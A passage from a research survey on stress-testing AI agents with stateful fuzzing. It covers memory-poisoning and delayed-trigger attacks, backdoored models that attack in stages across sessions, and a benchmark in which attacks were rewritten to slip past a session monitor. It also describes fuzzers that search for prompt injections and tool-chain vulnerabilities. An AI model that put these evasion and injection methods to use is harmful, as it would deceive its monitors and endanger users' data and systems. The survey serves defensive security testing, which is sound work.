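where r₋ᵢⱼ is the response without either of them. Suppose d is 1 when the harmful answer disappears and 0 when nothing changes. If the attack needs both entries, removing either one stops it, and so does removing both, which gives Ω = 1 + 1 − 1 = 1. If the entries are two copies of the same false statement, removing one changes nothing and removing both stops the attack, so Ω = 0 + 0 − 1 = −1. For the split attacks, the average was 0.176. That is positive, as one would expect of parts that work together, though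 well short of 1. Removing all the planted parts turned 88.9% of the harmful responses into clean ones.

The second case in this example matters for the copies that MemoryDojo found, because a tester who removes entries one at a time to see which is responsible will find that removing any single copy changes nothing. The benchmark is less informative about delay, since Gao and colleagues require only that the planting and the later request fall in different turns.

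An attacker who can tamper with the model itself can train it to carry out an attack in stages across sessions. In *Stateful Agent Backdoors*, Dai, Tang and colleagues (2026) trained four models to do this over five sessions, with progress saved in memory, and the models completed the attack in 71.7% to 94.7% of runs on average.

Azarafrooz (2026), in *Cross-Session Threats in AI Agents*, tested whether a monitor can recognise attacks spread over many sessions. In the benchmark, CSTM-Bench, a monitor reads written records of sessions and judges whether they contain an attack. The benchmark doesn't measure whether an agent falls for the attack. Each of its two versions has 54 scenarios: 26 attacks, 14 sets of ordinary work and 14 sets of harmless work that resembles an attack. Each version contains about 1,100 sessions, most of them harmless.

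In the first version, a monitor that judged each session separately could find something wrong in every attack. For the second version, Azarafrooz had another model rewrite the suspicious sessions until they passed that monitor or six attempts had failed. The rewriter had to keep the details that connect the sessions, such as file names and web addresses. All three monitors in the table use Claude Sonnet 4.6.

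| What the monitor reads | Attacks found, original version | Attacks found, rewritten version | False alarms on harmless lookalikes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each session separately | 26 of 26 | 14 of 26 | 9 of 14 |
| The full log of all sessions | 23 of 26 | 13 of 26 | 7 of 14 |
| A selection of 50 entries from the log | 25 of 26 | 19 of 26 | 3 of 14 |

The drop from 26 to 14 follows largely from the design, since the rewriter worked against that monitor. The result for the full log is more informative, because the monitor that read it found only half of the rewritten attacks, even though the log contained everything needed to connect the sessions and fitted easily into the model's context window. A selection of 50 entries worked better, perhaps because it left out most of the harmless material.

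Azarafrooz acknowledges that the study used 54 scenarios per version, models from a single family and untuned prompts. One scenario changes the detection rate by almost four points, so the results support the broad pattern more than the exact ranking. The scenarios are also synthetic, whereas *FragBench* (2026) drew its split attacks from 24 reports of real cyber incidents. Its detector likewise links fragments from one user.

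Several of the attacks in CSTM-Bench don't use the agent's memory. The pieces of an attack may instead build up in a database row, a shared folder or a queue of scheduled jobs, where nothing records which session they came from. In what Azarafrooz calls a mosaic attack, someone asks an agent hundreds of harmless questions and assembles the answers into a map of a company's network. This can work even if the agent remembers none of the questions, because the attacker keeps the answers.

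## How stateful fuzzing works in ordinary software

The multi-session tests described so far mostly use attacks and session orders that the experimenters chose in advance. But delay, order and the existing contents of memory can each change the result, and there are too many combinations to write out by hand. People who test network servers have a similar problem, since a server's response to one message depends on the messages before it. One solution is stateful fuzzing, which varies whole sequences of inputs and tracks the states they lead to.

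### The coverage-guided loop

AFL (American Fuzzy Lop) and LibFuzzer, two widely used fuzzers, rely on code coverage, a record of which parts of a program have run. The tester first compiles the program with extra instructions that log each branch, meaning each path the program can take at a decision such as an if-statement. The fuzzer then repeats four steps:

1. Pick a seed from the corpus, a growing collection of inputs.
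2. Mutate it, for example by flipping bits or deleting bytes.
3. Run the program on the mutant.
4. Save the mutant as a failure if the program crashed, add it to the corpus if it reached a new branch, and otherwise discard it.

The fuzzer keeps inputs that reach new branches, so it can build up a difficult input in stages. Once a mutant passes one check in the program, it becomes a seed, and its own mutants may pass the next check. The fuzzer needs no description of the input format. *StateAFL* (Natella, 2021) reports that Google's OSS-Fuzz service, which fuzzes open-source software, had found more than 30,000 bugs in 500 projects by June 2021.

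### A server behind a login

AFL's design suits a program that reads one file and gives the same output for the same input. A file server doesn't work like that. *AFLNET* (Pham, Böhme and Roychoudhury, 2020) gives the example of LightFTP, a small File Transfer Protocol (FTP) server that answers each message with a numeric code.

| Client's message | Response code | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| None (the connection opens) | 220 | Server ready |
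| USER foo | 331 | Password required |
| PASS foo | 230 | Logged in |
| MKD demo | 257 | Directory created |
| CWD demo | 250 | Moved into the directory |
| STOR test.txt | 150, then 226 | Transfer starts, then finishes |
| LIST | 150, then 226 | Listing starts, then finishes |
| QUIT | 221 | Goodbye |

The code that creates directories runs only after a successful login. A fuzzer that starts without a valid login would have to produce the name and password by chance. A nearly correct password usually runs the same branches as a completely wrong one, so coverage feedback can't guide the fuzzer toward the right one. A tester can supply the login by joining all the client's messages into one seed file, but the fuzzer then mutates every part of the file alike. Many of these mutations break the login, and the server rejects everything that follows.

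Code coverage also doesn't record the order of messages. *Stateful Greybox Fuzzing* (Ba, Böhme and colleagues, 2022) shows this with H2O, a web server that must receive a request's header before its data. If the data comes first, H2O runs the data handler, rejects the data, and then runs the header handler. The correct order runs the same two handlers, so a coverage-guided fuzzer that has already tried the wrong order records no new coverage for the correct one and may discard it, even though only the correct order leads easily to the code that processes the data.

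Before 2020, testers usually dealt with this by writing a model of the protocol by hand and using tools such as BooFuzz to generate messages from it. This takes expertise, and the model describes what the specification allows, which may differ from what the programmers built.

### AFLNet: response codes as states

Pham and colleagues built AFLNet to work out the model during fuzzing. It starts from recorded traffic between a real client and the server, and treats each response code as a state. The recorded session above gives the top line of this diagram:

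```
220 → 331 → 230 → 257 → 250 → 150 → 226 → 221
       └──→ 530 → 221
```

(The diagram leaves out the second file transfer.) To extend it, AFLNet picks a target state, favouring states that few mutants have reached and those that have led to discoveries before. It then selects a recorded sequence M that reaches the target and splits it into three parts. M₁ contains the messages needed to reach the state, M₂ the messages the server handles while still in that state, and M₃ the rest. The new sequence is

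M′ = ⟨M₁, mutate(M₂), M₃⟩

Suppose the target is state 331, where the server is waiting for a password. M₁ is then the USER message, M₂ is the PASS message, and M₃ is everything after it. One mutation changes the password to "bar". The server responds with 530 (not logged in), repeats that response for the commands that need a login, and sends a goodbye message after QUIT. State 530 is new, so AFLNet adds it to the diagram and keeps the sequence as a seed. If the target is state 230, M₁ contains the whole login, and AFLNet can try thousands of variations on the later commands without breaking the login.

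AFLNet sends M₃, the messages that follow the mutated ones, unchanged because Pham and colleagues noticed that a mutated message sometimes had no visible effect until a later response. Tests for delayed-trigger attacks continue past the session in which the attack is planted for the same reason.

On LightFTP, AFLNet covered 121% more branches in 24 hours than a version of AFL that could send its inputs over a network. On Live555, a video-streaming server, the gain was only 3.5% and not statistically significant. Pham and colleagues attribute this to Live555's shorter message sequences and to its having few states other than error states. AFLNet still found a critical flaw in Live555 that neither the adapted AFL nor BooFuzz found in 24 hours. The flaw depended on an undocumented shortcut between two states, so BooFuzz, whose model was based on the specification, couldn't reach it.

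*AFLNet Five Years Later* (Meng, Pham and colleagues, 2024), a larger evaluation by AFLNet's developers, gives a less favourable view of response codes. It compared code feedback alone with code and state feedback together on 12 servers. Adding state feedback increased the number of transitions between states about 36-fold on average, but increased code coverage by an average of only 0.01%. Two servers account for most of the 36-fold increase, and the median increase in transitions was about 80%. With code feedback turned off, state feedback still beat undirected fuzzing on six of the 12 servers, so it is useful for a system whose code the tester can't instrument.

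### StateAFL: fingerprints of memory

A response code gives the outcome of the latest request, which is often a poor indicator of the server's state. Natella compared AFLNet's states for LightFTP with the contents of the server's memory and found that five response codes corresponded to the same contents. AFLNet would treat these as five different states and fuzz from each. The opposite error, treating different states as the same, can occur on a web server, where a request that reads a page and one that changes stored data may both return code 200.

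StateAFL, Natella's fuzzer, reads the state from memory instead. When the tester compiles the server, StateAFL adds code that records each sizeable block of memory the server allocates and each message it sends or receives. At the end of every exchange, this code copies the blocks. StateAFL later discards copies of short-lived blocks, such as the buffer for a single reply, and keeps copies of blocks that last the whole session, which hold data such as the current directory and whether the user has logged in.

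StateAFL then reduces the remaining contents to a fingerprint using locality-sensitive hashing, which gives similar contents similar fingerprints. An ordinary hash would give a completely different fingerprint if one byte changed, and some bytes change on every run for reasons unrelated to the protocol. If a new fingerprint lies within a distance ε of a known one, StateAFL treats the two as the same state. To set ε, it runs each seed four times before fuzzing begins, measures how far the fingerprints of the repeated runs differ from those of the first, and takes the 90th percentile of those distances. It raises ε if five inputs in a row appear to reach new states.

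Natella tested StateAFL, AFLNet and the network version of AFL on 13 servers, with four 24-hour runs for each combination. All three achieved similar code coverage on six servers, and the two stateful fuzzers covered more code on the other seven. All three crashed the same four servers, and StateAFL alone crashed a fifth, ProFTPD. StateAFL's diagrams had fewer states than AFLNet's on eight of the 13 servers, including LightFTP, where StateAFL's had 11 and AFLNet's had 23. One extra bug is slight evidence that StateAFL finds more flaws. The stronger result is that it performed about as well as AFLNet without anyone having to write code to interpret each protocol's responses.

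### SGFuzz: state variables in the code

Programmers often write the state into the program themselves. Ba and colleagues examined the 50 most widely used open-source protocol implementations and found that all of them stored the current state in variables with named values, such as INIT or READY. In 44 of them, these variables had an enumerated type, meaning the programmer had listed every permitted value in advance. A simple text search can find such variables.

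Their fuzzer, SGFuzz, inserts a call wherever the program assigns a new value to one of these variables. It uses these calls to build a state transition tree. The root is the initial state, each node is a value that a variable took, and each path down the tree is a sequence of states that some input produced. Header-then-data and data-then-header follow different paths, so SGFuzz keeps both as seeds. It adds a mutant to the corpus if the mutant creates a new node or reaches a new branch.

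SGFuzz also uses the tree to decide how much effort, or energy, each seed deserves. Let e be the energy LibFuzzer would give a seed, n the number of nodes on its path, and r the number of those that inputs have visited less often than average. Let m be the number of mutants made from the seed so far, and s the number that followed the same path as the seed. Then

e₁ = e × (1 + r/n)

e₂ = e₁ × m/s

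with an upper limit of 10e. A seed with two rarely visited nodes out of eight, and with two out of ten mutants that stayed on its path, would get 1.25 × 5 = 6.25 times the usual energy. The second formula favours valid sequences, because almost any change to a valid sequence sends the program down a different path. SGFuzz first mutates the bytes whose changes created new nodes.

In 23-hour runs on eight programs, SGFuzz produced about 34 times as many distinct state sequences as LibFuzzer. Keeping inputs that added nodes to the tree increased the number about 4.4-fold, but most of the gain came from using the tree to choose seeds and bytes. Branch coverage rose by only 2.2%, but SGFuzz exposed known stateful bugs about twice as fast. It also found 12 new bugs, ten of them stateful. AFLNet found none of the 12, partly because it is slower. On one server, it ran fewer than ten inputs a second,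 while SGFuzz ran more than 1,000.

Tracking more states doesn't always help. The media program GStreamer has a variable for its confidence about a file's type, with values from 1 to 100. SGFuzz treated these as 100 states, spent its time exploring them, and covered 2.5% fewer branches than LibFuzzer.

The tree also leaves out what Ba and colleagues call implicit state, such as changes to files and databases that remain after a connection closes. This is the closest equivalent in these experiments to an agent's persistent memory. SGFuzz deliberately lets implicit state build up from one input to the next. When the program crashes, the tester can shorten the saved list of all earlier inputs step by step to the smallest set that still causes the crash. Three of the ten new stateful bugs came from accumulated implicit state, so resetting everything after each input might have hidden them.

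### ASA-Fuzz: a state model from LLM agents

In *When Fuzzing Becomes Agentic*, Yin, Chen and colleagues (2026) let LLM agents decide what counts as a program's state. Their system, ASA-Fuzz, uses these agents to test ordinary programs. One agent reads the source code and describes how the program behaves, another decides which values make up its state, and a third adds code to print those values. Two more write the starting seeds and a set of mutation functions in Python. The fuzzing loop then runs these functions and keeps any input that produces a state it hasn't recorded before.

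Yin and colleagues tried this on one program, a chess variant with a deliberate flaw that a player can reach only through a series of legal moves. The agents chose the board's 64 squares as the state and wrote mutation functions that used the current position, such as one that finds a legal knight move. Each fuzzer ran for two hours from the same seeds. AFL++ is an improved version of AFL, and Fuzz4All uses a language model to generate inputs.

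| Fuzzer | Distinct board positions | Median number of moves that changed the board |
|---|---|---|
| ASA-Fuzz | More than 100,000 | 25 |
| Fuzz4All | About 1,000 | 7 |
| AFL++ | Fewer than 1,000 | 3 |
| SGFuzz | Fewer than 1,000 | 2 |

AFL++ had slightly higher code coverage than ASA-Fuzz, but ASA-Fuzz reached 929 times as many board positions. Yin and colleagues think that AFL++ was mostly exploring the code that rejects bad input. The comparison somewhat favours ASA-Fuzz, because it was searching for board positions. They don't report whether any of the fuzzers triggered the flaw, and they didn't test the part of ASA-Fuzz that revises its strategy when progress stops. Still, the experiment shows that a language model can choose a useful state and write valid moves for a program with strict rules. The setup used about 1.25 million input tokens (the units of text that models process) and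 105,000 output tokens.

### What the technique assumes, and what an agent breaks

Stateful fuzzers need a way to return to a known state. AFLNet shuts down the server after each sequence of messages, but not between messages. *APFuzz* (2026) explains that some server fuzzers save a snapshot of the running program to avoid resending the opening messages. The multi-session benchmarks likewise reset agents between tests but not within them, so a return to a known state can still be possible when the tester controls the agent's files. With a hosted assistant, a tester may be able to delete saved memories but can't return the vendor's whole system to an earlier state.

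An LLM agent breaks the assumption that responses are repeatable. Meng and colleagues state that AFLNet assumes the same messages always produce the same state transitions. Natella used a benchmark that patches servers to turn off sources of randomness so that they behave this way. A language model may save a note in one run and refuse to save it in the next, and StateAFL's tolerance for small differences in memory doesn't cover a change that large. A sequence that reached a new state once may not reach it again, so M₁ no longer guarantees the starting state. If each session independently had the intended effect on memory 90% of the time, a five-session prefix would work only 59% of the time (0.9⁵).

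Agents are also too slow and expensive for a method that discards nearly everything it tries. Meng and colleagues consider AFLNet slow at about 20 executions a second, which is still 1.7 million a day. Leong's comparison of defences took 5,040 agent runs, and AFLNet would complete that many executions in just over four minutes. ASA-Fuzz can use language models economically because the models write the mutation functions in advance, but testing an agent means running a model in every session.

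Server fuzzers can usually detect a failure by a crash. Ba and colleagues also use AddressSanitizer, which stops a program when it misuses memory, so that fewer errors go unnoticed. But an agent that sends an invoice to the wrong address keeps running and, as in MemHarmBench, may finish its task normally. To detect such failures, the tester needs a fixed rule or a model judge. Even a small error rate matters because fuzzing involves so many runs. A judge that wrongly flagged 1% of harmless runs would raise 1,000 false alarms in 100,000 harmless runs.

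The three ways of identifying a server's state also differ in how well they work for agents. An agent's reply can look the same whether or not the agent has just saved a hostile rule, so the reply is a worse signal than a response code. The agent's software may have state variables, but it can store a harmless note and a poisoned one using the same code and the same variable values. Reading the memory directly, as StateAFL does, is more promising where the tester has access. But StateAFL's fingerprinting groups nearly identical contents into one state, and a poisoned memory may differ from a clean one only in an account number.

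## Fuzzers built for AI agents

Since 2025, researchers have built fuzzers for AI agents. These tools still pick a seed, change it, run it and decide whether to keep the result, but each step has to work differently. An agent's input is ordinary language, so flipping its bits produces nonsense. Branch coverage is also a poor guide, because the agent's behavior depends mostly on the model's choices, which branch coverage doesn't record. Zhang, Kang and colleagues (2026) point out in *VeriGrey* that Google's coding agent Gemini CLI runs the same code whether the model has chosen to read a file or to change one.

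Most of these fuzzers search for text that makes an agent misbehave during a single run. U-Fuzz, published in September 2026, also changes the agent's persistent memory, but it looks for mistakes in how the agent uses correct memories, not for attacks.

### Searching for prompt injections

Agent fuzzers developed from fuzzers for jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to break its safety rules. One such fuzzer, LLM-Fuzzer, uses known jailbreak templates as seeds and has a language model rewrite them. According to *Isolated but Exposed* (2026), a judge model decides whether each rewritten template worked, and successful ones join the pool of seeds.

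*AgentVigil* (Wang, Siu and colleagues, 2025) applied this approach to indirect prompt injection. AgentVigil is a black-box fuzzer, so it can observe whether an attack succeeded but not what happened inside the agent. Because one success or failure gives little information, it tries each new text on many tasks. It scores the text by its success rate, with a bonus for succeeding on a task where every earlier text had failed. When it picks the next seed, it balances high-scoring texts against those it has rarely tried.

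On 142 AgentDojo tasks, with OpenAI's o3-mini as the agent's model, the benchmark's handwritten attacks succeeded 38% of the time. AgentVigil's starting texts succeeded 63% of the time, and ten rounds of fuzzing raised this to 71%, so most of the improvement came from the starting texts. On VWA-adv, a benchmark for agents that use websites, the corresponding figures with GPT-4o were 36%, 54% and 70%, so fuzzing contributed nearly half of the improvement.

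The texts found against o3-mini also worked against that model on 65% of 173 tasks the search hadn't used, compared with 34% for the handwritten attacks. Against Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the same texts succeeded on only 4% of the unused tasks, compared with 8% for the handwritten attacks. These models are old, so the rates are a poor guide to current agents. But the comparison shows why a low attack success rate is weak evidence of safety when the tester developed the attacks on a different model.

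VeriGrey also records which tools the agent calls and in what order. This makes it a grey-box fuzzer, one that uses some information about the system's inner workings. If an injected text fails but gets the agent to call a new tool, or to call tools in a new order, VeriGrey keeps the text as a seed. It can then work toward a difficult goal in stages, much as AFL gets past a series of checks in a program.

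Zhang and colleagues compared VeriGrey with a black-box fuzzer modelled on AgentVigil. Across AgentDojo's 97 user tasks, with GPT-4.1, VeriGrey achieved 70.7% of the attacker's goals on average, compared with 37.7% for the black-box fuzzer. VeriGrey still achieved 59.6% without the tool records, so part of the difference comes from fitting its texts to the user's task. The records mattered most for hard goals, where removing them cut the success rate from 43.3% to 21.6%.

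VeriGrey comes close to testing memory in one experiment. One of the ten attack goals for Gemini CLI was to plant a malicious memory. VeriGrey and the black-box fuzzer both achieved it, but both failed once the experimenters limited the agent to the tools its task needed. However, Zhang and colleagues restrict their work to single sessions and describe no later session in which the planted memory could take effect. They also ran Gemini CLI in a single-use container, a sealed environment that the tester discards afterwards along with the agent's memory.

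### Following data into sensitive operations

A different kind of fuzzer looks for flaws in the agent's own code. In a taint-style vulnerability, a program passes untrusted input to a sensitive operation, such as running code or querying a database, without checking it properly. In an agent, the model often turns a user's words into an argument for a tool, and the tool's code accepts the argument without proper checks because it came from the model.

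Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Make Agent Defeat Agent*, built AgentFuzz to find such flaws. It starts from the sensitive operations in the agent's source code and traces back through the functions that lead to each one. Programmers usually name functions after what they do, so a language model can read the names and write an ordinary request that should make the agent use them. AgentFuzz sends the request, records which functions ran, and gives the request a score:

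F = αS + βD − P

S is a language model's rating, from 0 to 10, of how closely the functions that ran match the intended ones in meaning. D is 1/x, where x is the shortest distance in the program from any function that ran to the sensitive operation. P is a penalty that grows each time AgentFuzz picks the same request or the same route, which stops the search from getting stuck. Liu and colleagues set α and β to 0.5. S can add up to 5 points, while D adds at most 0.5 when the distance is at least one step, so the rating has much more influence than the distance.

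AgentFuzz then either rewords the best request so that the agent picks a more suitable function, or changes the data in it to satisfy a condition in the code. Its oracle monitors the sensitive operations and reports a vulnerability when a harmless test value reaches one. This gives a more definite result than having a model judge an agent's reply.

Liu and colleagues ran AgentFuzz on 20 open-source agents with 828 sensitive operations. It reported 34 previously unknown vulnerabilities in 14 of the agents, and they confirmed by hand that attackers could exploit all of them. The baseline, an earlier tool called LLMSmith that analyses code to find suspect routes, found 10 of the 34 and raised 332 false alarms. Liu and colleagues report that 23 of the 34 had entries in CVE, the public catalogue of security flaws, by publication. A similar fuzzer, AgentDoS, searches for requests that exhaust an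 agent's resources. It found 36 vulnerabilities in 16 of 20 agents, according to *Autonomy Comes with Costs*.

To see what AgentFuzz had missed, Liu and colleagues reviewed 83 operations that it had classed as safe. Users had no control over 78 of them, and proper checks protected four. The last was a real vulnerability in an agent called Devika, which stores the attacker's text during one interaction and passes it to the sensitive operation during a second interaction in the same chat. This is a second-order vulnerability, like stored XSS. At a rate of one in 83, AgentFuzz would have missed about ten vulnerabilities among all the operations it classed as safe, though an estimate from a single case could be far off. Liu and colleagues left detecting such flaws to future work.

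*ChainFuzzer* (Wu, Nan and colleagues, March 2026) covers some cases in which an agent stores data and uses it again. In the paper's example, a user asks for a patch to fix a bug, and the agent searches the web, downloads a file, saves it and runs it. Each step is reasonable for the task, but together they run a stranger's code on the user's machine. Tools can pass data directly, when one tool's output becomes another's input, or indirectly, through a file, a database record, a search index or a cache.

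ChainFuzzer first finds the tools that contain sensitive operations and works backwards to other tools that could supply their data. A language model discards chains of tools that no realistic task would need. ChainFuzzer then writes a request for each remaining chain. It compares the agent's steps with the intended ones and corrects the request until the agent follows the chain five times in a row, then sends test data through the chain. If the model refuses to handle the data, ChainFuzzer changes the data's form and tries again.

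Requests need this correction because agents seldom follow a long chain at the first attempt. In a sample of 200 chains, the agent completed the whole chain in 27.05% of runs with the initial requests and 95.45% with the corrected ones. Correcting requests is one way to deal with the unrepeatable behaviour that makes agents hard to fuzz. The vulnerabilities found this way are real weaknesses in the tools, but ordinary requests may reach them much less often, because the fuzzer's requests tell the agent which steps to take.

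Wu and colleagues tested 20 open-source agent applications with 998 tools, using GPT-5.1 as the agents' model. They confirmed 365 vulnerabilities in 19 of the applications, and 302 of these needed more than one tool. The attack came from outside content in 140 cases and from a malicious user in the other 225. A malicious user is a serious threat to a company that hosts an agent for the public, but less so to someone running an agent on their own computer.

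Wu and colleagues compared ChainFuzzer only with reduced versions of itself, so their results don't show whether it finds more vulnerabilities than AgentFuzz would on the same applications. Without the step that finds chains, ChainFuzzer confirmed 63 vulnerabilities, the same as the number of single-tool flaws in the full results. This supports their argument that testing tools one at a time misses most of the flaws. ChainFuzzer drives the agent through each chain with a single request, so it doesn't test cases where the agent saves a file in one session and runs it in another.

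### How U-Fuzz tests the use of memory

In *When Correct Memory Goes Wrong*, Meng, Tang and colleagues (2026) fuzz the memory state itself. Their tool, U-Fuzz, looks for memory-use failures, in which an agent has the right information but doesn't use it correctly. For example, the agent may miss a relevant memory because the user phrased the question differently, or prefer an old fact to a newer one.

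Let B(q, M) stand for what the tester can observe when an agent answers question q with memory state M. If the memory system shows its search results, this includes the ranked list of entries it retrieved as well as the agent's answer. U-Fuzz changes either the question or the memory, giving two kinds of comparison:

B(q, M) with B(q′, M)

B(q, M) with B(q, M′)

Making one mutation at a time lets the tester attribute a difference in the agent's answers to that mutation. But the answers also vary by chance, so a difference between two single runs isn't always due to the mutation.

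**Seeds.** U-Fuzz starts from checkpoints, which are memory states that an agent has built up through ordinary conversations. A seed consists of a checkpoint and a question about something in it. For example, the checkpoint might record that Emma lives in Chicago, and the question might be where she lives. U-Fuzz keeps two records for this seed. One lists possible changes, such as other people whose homes are also in memory. The other, which the search cannot access, holds the expected answer and the memory entries that support it.

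There are six types of mutation, three that change the question and three that change the memory. Most of these examples follow ones that Meng, Tang and colleagues give.

| Change | Example | What should happen |
|---|---|---|
| Reword the question | Ask where Emma lives in different words | The answer and its support stay the same |
| Ask about something else in memory | Ask where Bob lives | The agent uses Bob's record |
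| Ask about something not in memory | Ask for Emma's locker number | The agent gives no factual answer |
| Update a fact | Emma moves to Seattle | The new record ranks above the old one |
| Delete a fact | Remove the record of Emma's home | The agent no longer retrieves or uses it |
| Change something unrelated | Add that Bob likes skiing | The answer about Emma stays the same |

U-Fuzz uses only invented or private details in questions that memory can't answer. Otherwise the model might answer correctly from its training, and the tester couldn't tell whether memory affected the answer.

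U-Fuzz validates each mutant before running it, by checking that the change had the intended effect. A reworded question must still concern the same person, fact and period. After an update, the memory system must record Seattle as Emma's current home, although it may keep Chicago as history. If the tester can't read the memory directly, U-Fuzz needs other evidence, such as an operation log. It doesn't ask the agent whether it remembers the new fact, because that would use the behaviour under test to decide whether the test is valid. U-Fuzz discards any mutant it can't verify.

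**Paired runs.** U-Fuzz runs the original and the mutant from separate copies of the checkpoint. The agent may save something when it answers a question, and if the two runs shared a memory, the first could then affect the second. If a system doesn't allow copying, U-Fuzz recreates the checkpoint by replaying the conversation history in a new session.

**Oracle.** U-Fuzz decides whether a test has failed by checking the relation it expects between the two runs. Software testers call this metamorphic testing. For an update, let r⁺ be the rank of the highest entry that supports the new fact and r⁻ the rank of the highest entry that supports the old one. An entry that doesn't appear in the results has rank ∞. The test fails if

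r⁺ = ∞ or r⁻ < r⁺

In the original run, the search returns the Chicago record first, and the agent correctly answers Chicago. Suppose that after the update, the search returns the Chicago record first, a note about Bob second and the Seattle record third. Then r⁻ = 1 and r⁺ = 3, so U-Fuzz records a failure even if the agent reads all three entries and correctly answers Seattle. Such failures are still worth knowing about, since another search might return only the top two entries and miss the Seattle record, but their number doesn't measure how often the agent answers incorrectly.

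**Retention.** U-Fuzz then keeps the mutant as a seed if it retrieves an entry the search hadn't yet reached in that round or produces a new ranking, whether or not the test failed. A mutant that behaves in a new way without failing can therefore lead to later failures, as in AFL. AgentVigil, by contrast, scores its texts only on successful attacks. If U-Fuzz keeps the Seattle mutant, the next round can reword the question or delete the new record, so changes build up even though each test makes only one.

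### Changing the question, the memory or both

Meng, Tang and colleagues tested U-Fuzz on four memory systems: Mem0, A-MEM, Graphiti and MemOS. The checkpoints came from LoCoMo and LongMemEval-S, two benchmarks made up of long conversation histories and questions about them. The researchers also tested a version that changes only questions and one that changes only memories. The table shows the average number of distinct failures each version found on LoCoMo over three repetitions, with the same number of test runs for each version.

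| Memory system | Question changes only | Memory changes only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mem0 | 33.0 | 27.0 | 45.3 |
| A-MEM | 57.0 | 48.3 | 73.3 |
| Graphiti | 39.7 | 51.3 | 62.0 |
| MemOS | 41.3 | 27.3 | 53.7 |

The full version found the most failures on every system, without running more tests. Question changes were more productive than memory changes on every system except Graphiti, where memory changes were more productive. The pattern was the same on LongMemEval-S. Meng, Tang and colleagues suggest that updates and deletions matter more on Graphiti because they can alter its graph of people and relations, and therefore the paths that later searches take. The experiment doesn't isolate that cause, but removing the update or deletion mutations reduced the number of failures U-Fuzz found by more on Graphiti than on Mem0.

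Of the two restricted versions, the question-only one found failures sooner because it could reuse an existing checkpoint, but it began to run out of new failures earlier. The memory-only version started slowly because every test needed a new memory state, but it later found failures that changing the question couldn't trigger. A short trial would therefore make memory changes look less useful than they are.

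In these experiments U-Fuzz could see what the memory system retrieved. Many commercial assistants show only their answers, so Meng, Tang and colleagues also tested Mem0 and Graphiti with the retrieval results hidden from the fuzzer. The agents ran on GPT-5.5 or Claude Sonnet 4.6. This version of U-Fuzz keeps a mutant if the agent's answer to it differs enough in meaning from earlier answers in the same round. With both memory systems and both models, it found more failures than random mutation or a language model that generated and chose tests without feedback.

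With the search results hidden, a tester can't tell whether the agent retrieved the wrong memory or misread the right one. The update rule above no longer applies, because it depends on rankings. An agent that retrieves the Chicago record first but answers Seattle would pass in this setting, so failure counts from the two settings aren't comparable.

The hidden setting is also easier than testing a commercial assistant from outside. The experimenters ran the memory systems themselves, and U-Fuzz still needed proof that each change to memory had happened. On a hosted product with no log, memory page or similar evidence, a tester could only change the question.

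### Correct memories and poisoned ones

U-Fuzz treats the information in memory as correct and its own updates as legitimate, but neither is safe to assume in a security test. Its update rule checks whether the agent uses the newest value, and a successful poisoning attack may depend on the agent doing so. Suppose a hostile web page, not the user, had put the Seattle record into memory. The agent should keep answering Chicago, but the rule would count that as a failure. The agent would pass if the false record ranked first in the search results.

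The failure counts therefore don't measure resistance to poisoning. A memory system could have few failures in U-Fuzz because it accepts updates readily and ranks them highly, which may also make it easier to poison, as HERMES was in the tests by Dash and colleagues.

Some of U-Fuzz's tests do bear on security. The deletion test checks whether a memory system stops using an entry after someone removes it, which users and administrators rely on when they clean up after an attack. A system that keeps retrieving a deleted home address might also keep retrieving a deleted hostile instruction. Passing the test is weaker evidence that a cleanup would work, because U-Fuzz can identify and remove every entry that supports a fact, whereas someone cleaning up after an attack may not know about copies the agent has made since.

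The test that changes something unrelated also shows whether a memory write about one subject can disturb an answer about another. An attacker might exploit such a weakness, but U-Fuzz makes only harmless changes and doesn't look for the changes that would do the most damage.

U-Fuzz also checks only the agent's answer. Its questions are about facts, such as where someone lives or which instruments a person plays. It doesn't check whether a memory leads the agent to send an email, make a payment or run a program, which are the goals of many attacks described earlier.

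U-Fuzz's feedback, like StateAFL's fingerprints, could fail to distinguish a true value from a false one. Where possible, U-Fuzz identifies a retrieved entry by its subject and attribute, such as "Emma, home", and leaves out the value. Two records that give different account numbers for the same supplier could then count as the same entry. This is sensible for reaching new parts of memory, but it could hide a poisoned record.

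### No published fuzzer for delayed attacks

As of early December 2026, no published fuzzer appears to search for memory-poisoning or delayed-trigger attacks across sessions. Existing tools have some of the parts needed for such a search, but they limit either the state they test or the kind of failure they look for.

| Fuzzer | What it changes | What guides the search | State covered by one test |
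|---|---|---|---|
| AgentVigil | Text that an attacker controls | Whether attacks succeed | One task |
| VeriGrey | Text or skills that an attacker controls | Success and the order of tool calls | One session |
| AgentFuzz | The user's request | Closeness to a sensitive operation | One interaction |
| ChainFuzzer | The user's request and the test data | The agent's steps and the model's refusals | Files and records passed along one chain of tools |
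| U-Fuzz | A question or a memory state | Retrieved entries, or answers if retrieval is hidden | Memory from a long history, then one question |

The fuzzers often store a lot of information from earlier attempts. AgentFuzz keeps a separate chat for each seed, in which its language model can review earlier attempts, and VeriGrey keeps a database of every tool sequence it has encountered. This memory improves the fuzzer's next attempt, but it doesn't show what the agent under test would do in a later session.

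LLM-Fuzzer appears in *Isolated but Exposed*, a paper about agents with persistent memory, but the attack in that paper extracts private information from memory and doesn't plant anything there. *Trojan Hippo Bench* (2026) is closer to a fuzzer for attacks that span sessions. It uses the delayed email attack that Das and colleagues tested, and it includes an automated loop that generates new versions of the attack. The loop follows a preset pattern of injection in one session and activation in another. It could find better ways to carry out that attack, but it doesn't search more generally for unknown sequences of sessions that lead to harm. The process that strengthened the payloads in MemoryDojo is similarly narrow in purpose, although it uses results from later sessions.

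*Transferable End-to-End Optimization for Indirect Long-Term Memory Poisoning in LLM Agents* (Zang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents PipePoison. Like InjecMEM, it refines a single poisoning text toward a chosen goal instead of exploring many different failures. Such work shows how severe a known type of attack can be. A fuzzer would be expected to find several types of failure, including some that nobody had thought to specify.

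The names of tools don't always follow this distinction. Wang, Siu and colleagues first presented AgentVigil as a fuzzing framework, but the conference version, *AGENTVIGIL*, calls it an optimisation framework. Both descriptions fit, because AgentVigil keeps a varied pool of texts and also tries to raise their success rate. A developer who reads that an agent passed a fuzzing campaign therefore needs to know whether the tester ran later sessions and what counted as a failure in them.

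## Measuring how much of the memory state has been tested

When a fuzzing campaign finds no failures, the agent may be sound, or the tests may never have reached the part of its memory where the fault lies. Coverage metrics help a tester judge which is more likely. Branch coverage is a poor guide for agents, so researchers have instead counted things such as states, sequences of calls and memory entries.

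### States, transitions and sequences of calls

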